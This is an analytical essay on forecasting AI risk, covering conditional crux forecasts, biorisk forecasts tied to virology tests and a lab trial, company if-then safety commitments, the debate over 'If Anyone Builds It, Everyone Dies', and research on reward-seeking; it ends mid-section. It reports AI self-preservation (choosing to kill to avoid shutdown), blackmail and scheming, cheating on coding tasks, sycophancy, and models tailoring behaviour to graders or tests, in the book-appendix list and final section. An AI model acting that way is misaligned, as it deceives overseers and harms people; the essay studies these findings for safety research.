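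Some other events that people often discuss were not cruxes. The median participant on each side would not change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4 per cent a year from 2023 to 2030, or if the government began to require tests of AI systems before release. Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for a bet on economic growth, but a moderate rise in growth would apparently not have helped settle the disagreement between these two groups.

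The most informative 2030 question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from an earlier FRI tournament would put extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. The median sceptic's forecast would stay the same whatever the researchers said. If at least three said so, the median concerned forecast would fall to 6 per cent and the gap would shrink. But both groups thought this unlikely, and if it didn't happen, the median concerned forecast would rise to about 32 per cent. The question about researchers is therefore expected to widen the disagreement more than any other the study examined. Participants probably assumed that their peers would have a good reason to change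 their minds, but the questions don't specify that reason, so they are poor guides to what to watch for.

The effects are small partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising it to 1 per cent. The two sides also disagree mainly about what happens after 2030, so a question that resolves in 2030 can hardly settle their disagreement. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Their probabilities of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as the loss of half the population, were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent.

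### Conditional forecasts as a model of the world

The probability someone assigns to extinction reveals little about how they arrived at it. Molly Hickman (2025), who worked on both FRI studies, argues in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* that conditional forecasts can make this reasoning visible. She developed the argument with Rajashree Agrawal, and they treat each crux as a parameter in a person's model of the world. Two people who disagree about U can then check whether they disagree about how likely a crux is, how much it matters, or how it relates to other cruxes.

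On the question about aligned AGI, for example, someone who thinks its absence in 2070 would be bad news probably imagines a world with dangerous AGI, while someone who finds that absence reassuring probably imagines a world without AGI. Their probabilities of extinction alone would not have shown this difference.

Answering such questions can also lead experts to revise their original forecast. In Hickman's example, an expert first puts U at 10 per cent, then considers a related event and gives probabilities for U with and without it. Combined, these imply a probability of 13 per cent for U. The two figures are inconsistent, so the expert can now decide which to trust.

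When an expert's numbers are inconsistent, Hickman doesn't force them to agree, arguing that a crux that changes someone's mind just by being considered must be informative. But if the expert now thinks that U has a probability of 13 per cent whether or not the event happens, the event is irrelevant to U. The formula compares both figures with the original 10 per cent, so it still gives the event 1.4 per cent of the maximum value, a higher score than 19 of the 23 questions that the superforecasters rated. Asking for a revised P(U) before calculating the score would avoid this.

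Another difficulty is that people disagree about which questions are distinct. One person may think that the competence of institutions alone determines how governments will handle several different crises, while another may judge each crisis separately. The first will find several questions redundant that the second considers essential. Rosenberg's team put the same questions to everyone, which makes answers easy to compare but may hide such differences. Hickman suggests that people instead forecast on each other's trees.

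Seven of the superforecasters also gave FRI probabilities for all sixteen combinations of four leading cruxes, including CX30. If all four happened, their average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times as high. This is closer to a full model than a list of separate cruxes is, but the number of combinations doubles with each added crux, reaching 1,024 for ten cruxes.

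Language models may make good cruxes easier to find. At a forecasting conference in 2023, Hickman and Agrawal asked people to judge cruxes written either by other participants or by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without telling them which. In this very small test, the judges found the model's cruxes more informative on average.

### Dates, and forecasts about oneself

Conditional trees still depend on dates. U has to happen before 2100, and most of the cruxes have to happen by 2030, 2050 or 2070. If AI systems first exclude millions of people from voting in 2031, CX30 will already have resolved negatively, although its author would presumably be just as alarmed. A date-free version would measure how much the first such event, whenever it came, would change a person's estimate of the probability of extinction. One advantage of the deadline is that the absence of an event by 2030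 also becomes evidence.

P(C) can get a Brier score once its deadline passes, but P(U|C) can't be scored until 2100, and if U happens there may be nobody left to score it. FRI can check much sooner whether people changed their minds as much as they expected to. A high value of information is a forecast about one's own future beliefs, and people may not update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved.

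This check works even if nothing dramatic happens. The superforecaster who found CX30 so informative put the probability of extinction at 0.1 per cent. By the rule that links the four probabilities, this person should halve that to about 0.05 per cent if CX30 has not happened by its deadline, other things being equal. In practice, much else will have happened by then, so it will be hard to tell which event changed anyone's mind.

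These forecasts may not be stable. Rosenberg's team asked about two separate incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant would have raised the probability of catastrophe to 37 per cent if this happened. When the participants spent about an hour on the question, the median fell to 17 per cent, lower than their median if the incidents did not happen, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. Such incidents could show that AI is dangerous, but they could also frighten governments into acting in time.

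Larger samples would help separate such noise from real disagreement. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened U and four of the best cruxes to public forecasting, with a pair of questions for each crux about the probability of U if the crux happens and if it does not. When a crux resolves, one question in its pair will become void, but the other will stay open until 2100.

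## Biological risk forecasts tied to AI test results

McCaslin's team measured how much people expected to learn from future events, but couldn't yet check whether those people would change their minds as they had said. Two other FRI studies come closer to such a check. In both, participants estimated the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak and how that risk would change if AI did well on a particular test. AI companies face a similar question, because many have promised to add safeguards once their models reach certain abilities.

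### The July 2025 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025, reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

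The participants then considered thirteen things AI might become able to do. One was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. If AI managed this in early 2026, the median expert would put the risk for 2028 at 1.5 per cent, five times the earlier estimate. The generalists gave similar answers.

Another scenario assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which raised the median to 1.25 per cent. The median fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Based on these medians, the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The 0.4 per cent applies only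 to the influenza scenario, so it doesn't show how far the same safeguards would reduce the 1.5 per cent.

### A wrong date and a risk that is hard to test

The virology question contains two forecasts, one about when AI will match the best team and one about the risk if it does. Most participants got the timing badly wrong. They expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

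Part of the error may have come from misjudging how well virologists would do on the test. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers measured the performance of teams of virologists only after collecting the forecasts, so participants had to guess the virologists' score as well as the speed of AI progress. Someone who predicted o3's score exactly could still have got the date wrong by overestimating the virologists.

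The experts' wrong date for AI passing the test also affects their 0.3 per cent risk estimate. If a single expert gave a 0.3 per cent risk overall and a 1.5 per cent risk if AI passed by early 2026, that expert could give the condition at most a 20 per cent chance, because 0.2 × 1.5 per cent is 0.3 per cent. So the low overall figure may have depended on the belief that AI was years away from passing. An expert who learned that o3 had passed and still accepted the conditional forecast should have raised the overall risk to 1.5 per cent. Otherwise, the expert would have to explain what was wrong with the conditional forecast, perhaps that the test was easier than it sounded.

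The condition has been met, so the forecast of 1.5 per cent applies, but the outcome can hardly test it. A 2028 without such an epidemic is only 1.2 per cent more likely if the risk is 0.3 per cent than if it is 1.5 per cent. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, provided that investigators could agree that people had caused it, though those people might not have used AI.

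This is a common problem with forecasts of rare disasters, and a better scoring formula won't solve it. Researchers can instead test the steps that are supposed to lead to the disaster. For example, they can test whether an AI that does well on written questions can help an untrained person do laboratory work.

### Forecasting a laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, tested this step in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance, and the main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI completed the tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the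 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

FRI asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives these medians. The last column divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it.

| Forecasters | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
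| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates and the virologists were furthest off, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The virologists look better if one compares the ratios, which are closer to what the trial set out to measure. They greatly overestimated what beginners can do in a laboratory, but expected AI to make less difference, relatively speaking, than the superforecasters did. (This is a rough comparison, since the ratio of two medians needn't be the median of the individual ratios.)

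The trial is much stronger evidence against the forecast of a 27 per cent success rate than against the forecast that AI would roughly double success. If each participant with AI had a 27 per cent chance, about 21 of the 77 should have succeeded, and a result as low as four would almost never happen. But the two groups had only nine successes between them, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62, and still includes a doubling.

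There was also weaker evidence that AI helped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more participants reached the step with AI than without it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that AI probably had no large effect, though there were signs of a modest one. A forecast of "some help, but little effect on finishing" would have done well.

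The trial gives a reason to doubt the 2025 study's jump from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, which was conditional on AI passing a written test. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, notes that o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet people in the trial with access to the leading models of that summer were no more likely to finish than those without it. Passing the written test therefore implied less about practical help than many experts had thought.

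The mechanism behind this result is less clear. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Another possible explanation is that AI can't pass on the hands-on skill that people acquire only through practice. The paper reports that models from 2026 are more accurate, so the trial's result could go out of date quickly if wrong advice was the main obstacle, but should last longer if it was a lack of practical skill.

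### Did people update as they had said they would?

FRI also asked the 77 forecasters how different trial results would change their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, and surveyed them again after they learned the real result. Comparing the two sets of answers can show whether the forecasters changed their estimates as they had said they would.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a trial is equally likely to find a success rate with AI of 5 per cent or 25 per cent, and would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3 per cent after the first result and 0.7 per cent after the second. The estimate before the trial should be halfway between these, at 0.5 per cent. If the trial finds 5 per cent, the estimate should fall to 0.3 per cent, and readers can check whether it does without waiting to see if an outbreak occurs. A forecaster who stays at 0.5 per cent has either learned something else in the meantime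 or didn't mean the original answer.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 had lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 had left it unchanged and 9 had raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Most of those who changed their estimates lowered them, as expected, since the trial had found less help from AI than most of them had predicted. More than half of the 65 did not lower their estimates, though some of them may have been consistent, because they had predicted the trial's result well or had never thought it important for outbreak risk.

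The published medians allow only a rough check. The median forecast of the risk was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of participants succeeded, and 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent did. The actual success rate with AI was 5.2 per cent, and the median forecast afterwards was 0.2 per cent, slightly below the 0.3 per cent forecast for a 5 per cent success rate.

These medians could match even if individual forecasters didn't revise their estimates as they had said they would. For example, three forecasters might say that a given result would put their risk estimates at 0.1, 0.3 and 1 per cent. When the result arrives, the first moves to 1 per cent, the second to 0.3 and the third to 0.1. The median is 0.3 per cent both times, but two of the three estimates differ tenfold from what the forecasters had said. A proper check would compare each person's earlier answer with their later one.

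Another pair of medians looks inconsistent, because nearly the same success rate went with very different risks. In the first survey, the median forecaster expected a success rate of 27 per cent with AI and put the outbreak risk at 0.3 per cent. But when forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, the median risk rose to 0.7 per cent. Perhaps these medians come from different people. The condition may also have implied something different depending on what forecasters already knew. Someone who knows that 5 per cent succeeded in 2025 would take a result of 25 per cent a year later as evidence that AI is improving fast, but someone who had expected 27 per cent all along would not.

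The second survey also can't isolate the effect of the trial. New AI models came out during those months, and participants saw one another's forecasts as well as the trial result. Their estimates moved closer together, and seeing either could be the reason. A future study could withhold the result from a random part of the group until after the second survey. Any change shared by both parts would then be due to something other than the result.

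The changes were also small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts of outbreak risk ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. The median forecast of the 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent, so greater accuracy about the trial was associated with only slightly lower estimates of the risk.

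After seeing the result, forecasters expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts are void if nobody repeats the trial. They would also be hard to tell apart with a study of the same size, because if the true rate were 7 per cent, chance alone could easily produce a result anywhere between about 1 and 13 per cent among 77 people.

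### Why the two surveys cannot be compared directly

The median risk was 0.3 per cent in both the 2025 study and the first survey of the second study, but the two figures come from different groups. The first is the median of 46 experts, and the second is the median of 77 people, of whom 30 were superforecasters. The equal medians therefore do not show that forecasters ignored o3's success on the virology test, even though the first group had said that such a success would raise the risk to 1.5 per cent.

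The outcomes differ too. The second study counted any human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people *or* did a trillion dollars of damage. A person who answered both questions should give the second a probability at least as high as the first, so the perceived risk of mass death could have fallen even if the two forecasts are identical.

The conditions also differ, because a score on a written test and the success of beginners in a laboratory are evidence about different steps towards an outbreak. The forecast risk rose fivefold with the written test result and only roughly doubled with a good laboratory result, which doesn't show that forecasters find the written test more informative. Asking the original 68 participants again, with the original wording, would be the direct way to learn whether o3's success changed anyone's mind.

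### From forecasts to if-then commitments

AI companies use a similar conditional form in their safety policies. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, defines an if-then commitment as a promise that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Even to keep a model with this ability, a developer would first have to prevent users from getting this advice and terrorists from stealing the model.

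Unlike a forecast, a commitment like this is a promise about what a company will do, and the company breaks it by meeting the condition and not acting. But each commitment still depends on forecasts much like those of the 2025 study, namely that the capability would increase the risk and that the safeguards would bring it back down.

Karnofsky saw the form as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never. The first group would get safeguards quickly, and the second would expect to have to do little more than testing. The 2025 study shows why this is attractive. Most of its participants were wrong by at least five years about when AI would match the best virologists. A rule triggered by the test result would have applied at once, while one that started in 2030 would have come too late.

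Dates still matter under such a rule because safeguards take time to build. A company that expects to reach a tripwire in five years will hire fewer people to prepare than one that expects to reach it in five months. If the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready, the company has to delay its model or break its promise. METR's post recommends developing safeguards before any trial shows they are needed, and notes that the filters companies now use against weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

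Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Four new leading models came out while the participants were in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the laboratory work finished. METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using quicker tests in between. That schedule works only if a company can still strengthen its safeguards after release. It can't once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone can then run a copy.

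### When a company can't tell whether it has reached the threshold

Tests do not always give a clear yes or no, which makes a tripwire harder to apply. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when tests show that the capability is near. Anthropic used such a rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but applied them anyway, partly to gain experience with them. It later said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons.

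The wording of a rule determines what a company must do when test results are inconclusive. Suppose that after all its tests a company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a model has the capability. It can wait if the rule is "add safeguards once tests show the capability", but it has to act if the rule is "add safeguards unless tests rule it out". The second rule is safer, but it will sometimes require safeguards for a model that lacks the capability. That may be acceptable for a filter that blocks a narrow class of requests, but harder to accept for a pause of several years.

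Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, described this doubt as a "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). More than nine months after the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite much effort, including a randomised trial. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross. This is a resolution problem for forecasters, because the rules specify what follows from a yes or a no, but test results can remain inconclusive for a long time.

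Expensive consequences also bias the judgment of whether a model has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under Anthropic's earlier policy, a higher threshold could require very expensive security or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. A forecaster who resolves their own question has the same conflict of interest, usually with much less money at stake.

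Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped the implied promise to pause, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It kept its existing protections and turned some of the harder requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause for this situation. They prefer honesty about such limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but worry that others will use the change as an excuse. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, which have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

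Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The company promises to keep or improve the protections it introduced in 2025 for models at the lower threshold, and to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use for models at the higher one.

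Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, according to its policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test among the tests for the lower threshold. So a result that forecasters in 2025 treated as a warning sign now also informs Anthropic's decisions, although the laboratory trial showed that a model can score high and still give little practical help.

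The conditions also change. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. Nobody could reword an open question in a forecasting contest, but a safety policy has to be easier to change, because a threshold written in 2023 may describe the wrong danger in 2026. Anthropic published the revision with the changes marked, so outsiders can compare the old and new thresholds.

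## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": predicting an outcome without its path

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every human will die. They don't say when this will happen or claim to know how. Theirs is the best-known forecast of human extinction from AI, but it offers no early check like a virology test, which a company can run on its model long before anyone uses the model to start an outbreak.

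### The thesis as a conditional forecast

S.K., a pseudonymous defender of the book, summarises the mechanism chapter by chapter. Training gives an AI goals that at best resemble what the training rewarded, and what it rewarded may differ from what the developers wanted. These goals are hard to predict and unlikely to include human flourishing. An AI that is much more capable than people will therefore come into conflict with them and win. Three chapters are a story about one such AI, called Sable, but the argument doesn't depend on events following that route.

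The book compares training with evolution. It would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow large, colourful tails. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as hard to predict what an AI will want once it has more power. They call its eventual preferences "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

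The predicted outcome is clear, but someone still has to define "superintelligence" and decide how different a method must be from today's before the forecast no longer covers it. The forecast also has no time limit. If people were still alive five years after someone built a superintelligence, a defender could say that the AI was waiting for a better moment or wasn't really superintelligent.

Once those gaps are filled, the thesis is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence with current methods and people were still alive ten years later. If the forecast came true, though, nobody would be left to record it. The last chapters call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence. If governments followed that advice for good, the forecast would be void, and nobody would learn whether it was right.

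### When the end is easier to predict than the route

When people ask for earlier predictions, Yudkowsky answers that endpoints can be easier to predict than the points in between. This is sometimes true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. A person who can't predict a single move by the chess program Stockfish can still be almost certain that it will beat them.

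Both examples, however, rest on extensive experience. Physicists have measured half-lives on enormous numbers of atoms, and chess programs have beaten people in many games, but nobody has seen what happens after a superintelligence appears. The rules of chess also guarantee several things that are only assumptions in the AI forecast, such as that there are two sides with opposed aims and that one side's win is the other's loss. AIs may not all be on the same side, and an AI might get what it wants without killing anyone.

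A good theory that predicts an outcome usually also implies something about the events leading to it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where telescopes will see it next month. Someone who expects Stockfish to win a chess game can predict that another strong program will rate Stockfish's position more and more highly as the game goes on. It is fair to ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory in particular implies about AI in the next few years, though not to ask them for the date of superintelligence or the name of the company that builds it.

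People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Leonardo da Vinci saw that birds could fly and inferred that people might one day build flying machines. He was right, although his designs were wrong. But his argument established only that flight was possible. The corresponding argument about AI is that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, which is much weaker than the claim that it will kill everyone.

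### The charge that nothing could refute it

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and none about earlier systems. They object that the thesis can be proved wrong only after someone has taken the risk it describes, so nothing can give people reason to trust it beforehand. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence.

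They also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares have treated past evidence. They say the two foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make models with today's abilities friendly, and then said their theories had always allowed for both.

The book's online appendix does offer evidence from existing systems. It lists six kinds of behaviour:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote computer worms and left messages for itself.
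- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that these cases fit a theory of "alien drives" much better than the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are human, since Hitler was a person and people also flatter, cheat and blackmail one another.

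Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of testers finding serious misbehaviour in a new model is 90 per cent under the theory of alien drives, 85 per cent under a theory of human drives, and 30 per cent under the theory that niceness is easy. If testers find misbehaviour, the odds of alien drives over easy niceness triple, but the odds of alien drives over human drives rise by only about 6 per cent. The six cases can therefore count heavily against the theory that niceness is easy while giving little reason to favour alien drives, the theory Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, over human drives.

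With the same numbers, if testers found nothing wrong, the odds of alien drives over easy niceness would fall to a seventh of their previous value, since 10 divided by 70 is 1/7. If misbehaviour is evidence for the thesis, its absence in tests that would have revealed it is evidence against the thesis.

### What the rival theories rule out

The critics need to make predictions too, because "human drives" can cover almost anything some person has done. S.K. cites GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, and a similar tendency in two Claude models, as a drive that isn't human. A critic could answer that human mystics have had stranger fixations. Neither side said beforehand what would count as alien, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement.

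It may not matter much whether an AI's drives are alien. One reader, commenting on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a single superintelligent human would also be very dangerous, because that person would have preferences other people don't share. Another replied that this is a different argument from the book's. The reply is right, so refuting the claim about alien drives would still leave this reason for worry. Barnett and colleagues say that if people would accept superintelligent humans, they should accept AIs that are morally similar to humans, but someone who wouldn't trust one person with that much power can reject the premise.

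Yudkowsky and Soares say the friendliness of current models is weak evidence about their goals, because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the same argument applies to anybody. In their example, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

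A gift of cookies doesn't change the probability of poison if a generous coworker and a poisoner are equally likely to bring them. That probability stays low because of long experience with coworkers. We have no comparable experience with AI systems that could get away with an attack. S.K. points out that no current model could survive without people, so a hostile model would have no reason to attack yet. On this view, the thesis and its rivals predict the same behaviour today, so people's probabilities still rest on their theoretical arguments alone. Friendliness is therefore poor evidence against the thesis, but nothing in today's behaviour supports a probability near 100 per cent either.

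### Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

The theoretical dispute is partly about evolution. Barnett and his co-authors argue that natural selection can shape a mind only coarsely, because it works through a genome that contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think it resembles human learning more than it resembles evolution. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably learn to condemn it too.

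A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replies that gradient descent adjusts all those connections using a simple formula for measuring error and a standard rule for reducing it, and that both would easily fit into DNA. Developers can adjust every connection without knowing which adjustments would produce the motives they want. S.K. adds that societies have condemned extramarital sex as firmly as lending at interest, with much less success.

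Neither analogy can decide the matter, but experiments can show whether training produces something other than what the trainer wanted, and training has long done so. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay uses this example to argue that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for foreseeing such failures, since researchers knew about them before he wrote about them. A correct prediction supports a theory over its rivals only if the rivals didn't predict the same thing.

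Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers can learn from weaker systems, but they argue that there is a gap between "before", when an AI can't kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it can. Methods that worked before the gap have to work after it on the first try. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu question why the change should be so sharp. They expect a stage in which AIs, like Microsoft, are too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world, and in which people can still find and correct problems. Language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

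The book's appendix anticipates part of this reply with a story about enslaved dragons that will roast their owners once mature, whether they grow up slowly or quickly. Barnett and his co-authors object that nobody knows how dragons develop. But as the story suggests, slow progress helps only if the immature system reveals what the mature one will do. An AI that recognises a test can behave well during it for reasons that won't apply later. A record of successful fixes is therefore better evidence if the fixes keep working in more capable models and in situations that the models don't take for tests.

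### Warnings that come too early

Critics often add that people have warned about AI before and nothing happened. Scott Alexander answers this in an essay with an analogy (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). A doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and seems to be wrong each time. The patient then ignores the warning about 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that saying "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" isn't a failed prediction when nothing happens.

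He is right about each warning on its own. A doctor who gives a 10 per cent chance of harm at a dose that proves safe gets a Brier score of 0.01, which is very good. Only a doctor who was certain of harm gets the worst possible score of 1. But a long run of safe doses should still lower confidence that the drug is dangerous at all.

A commenter at Astral Codex Ten shows how slowly confidence can fall when a predicted event doesn't happen. Someone is 99 per cent sure that an event will come within 1,000 days and thinks every day equally likely. After 500 days without it, they should still be 98 per cent sure, but after 990 they should be only about 50 per cent sure. Over those 990 days, the chance that the event comes the next day rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. A run of false alarms can therefore make a danger less likely to arrive at all but more likely to arrive soon.

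It matters a lot whether someone who warns of disaster names the level of AI capability that would bring it. Suppose AI will pass through ten levels, and two forecasters each give an 80 per cent chance that one of them brings disaster. One forecaster spreads the 80 per cent evenly, with 8 per cent on each level. The other puts 72 per cent on level six, say the point where AI matches the best human researchers, and divides the rest among the other nine.

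| Levels passed safely | Even spread: disaster still to come | Even spread: at the next level | Level six named: disaster still to come | Level six named: at the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 79% | 75% |
| 6 | 62% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| 9 | 29% | 29% | 4% | 4% |

Five safe levels hardly change the forecast of someone who named level six as the likely point of disaster, and they shouldn't, because that forecaster expected those levels to be safe. If the sixth is also safe, the forecaster's probability of disaster falls from 79 to 15 per cent. The forecaster who spread the probability evenly across the levels loses confidence gradually, without a single decisive test. Critics are right to object when someone adds a new level each time the last one proves safe, because that person would never lose any confidence.

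Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster from superintelligence, a level no AI has reached, so the safety of GPT-4 or GPT-5 doesn't refute anything in their book. But "superintelligence" covers a wide range of capability. Unless they say where in that range they expect the disaster, a safe system within it would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

The example also treats each level as either safe or fatal, with no warning signs. Alexander had made a similar point using Fidel Castro, arguing that each year an old man survives is no evidence that he is immortal. A reader at Astral Codex Ten noted that old people usually die of illnesses with symptoms. If doctors find no cancer, the chance that Castro dies of it next month is much lower than you would estimate from a table of death rates. If the drives that Yudkowsky and Soares fear develop gradually, researchers should likewise be able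 to look for symptoms in weaker systems.

### Testing whether models aim to please the grader

One candidate is reward-seeking, which may arise when a grader scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, though people often confuse the two. Reward-hacking is taking actions that score well but that the designers didn't intend, as when a simulated boat spins in circles to collect points. Reward-seeking is reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. A model that decides not to cheat only because a grader would catch it is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking.

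Such a model behaves exactly as its developers want for as long as the grader rewards what they want. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one way of writing code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. For a coding habit *f*, the measure is

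gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it and the other authority doesn't − rate of *f* when the preferences are swapped

If a model uses *f* 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. The team chose habits that make no difference to quality, such as using single or double quotation marks, so that a model would have little other reason to switch. It had to set the two authorities against each other because, in early trials with documents about only one, models guessed that the others would want the same thing. It also could not state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model may take that for a test.

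The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. In short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. Preferences among the other authorities changed little.

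The clearest result concerns honesty. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

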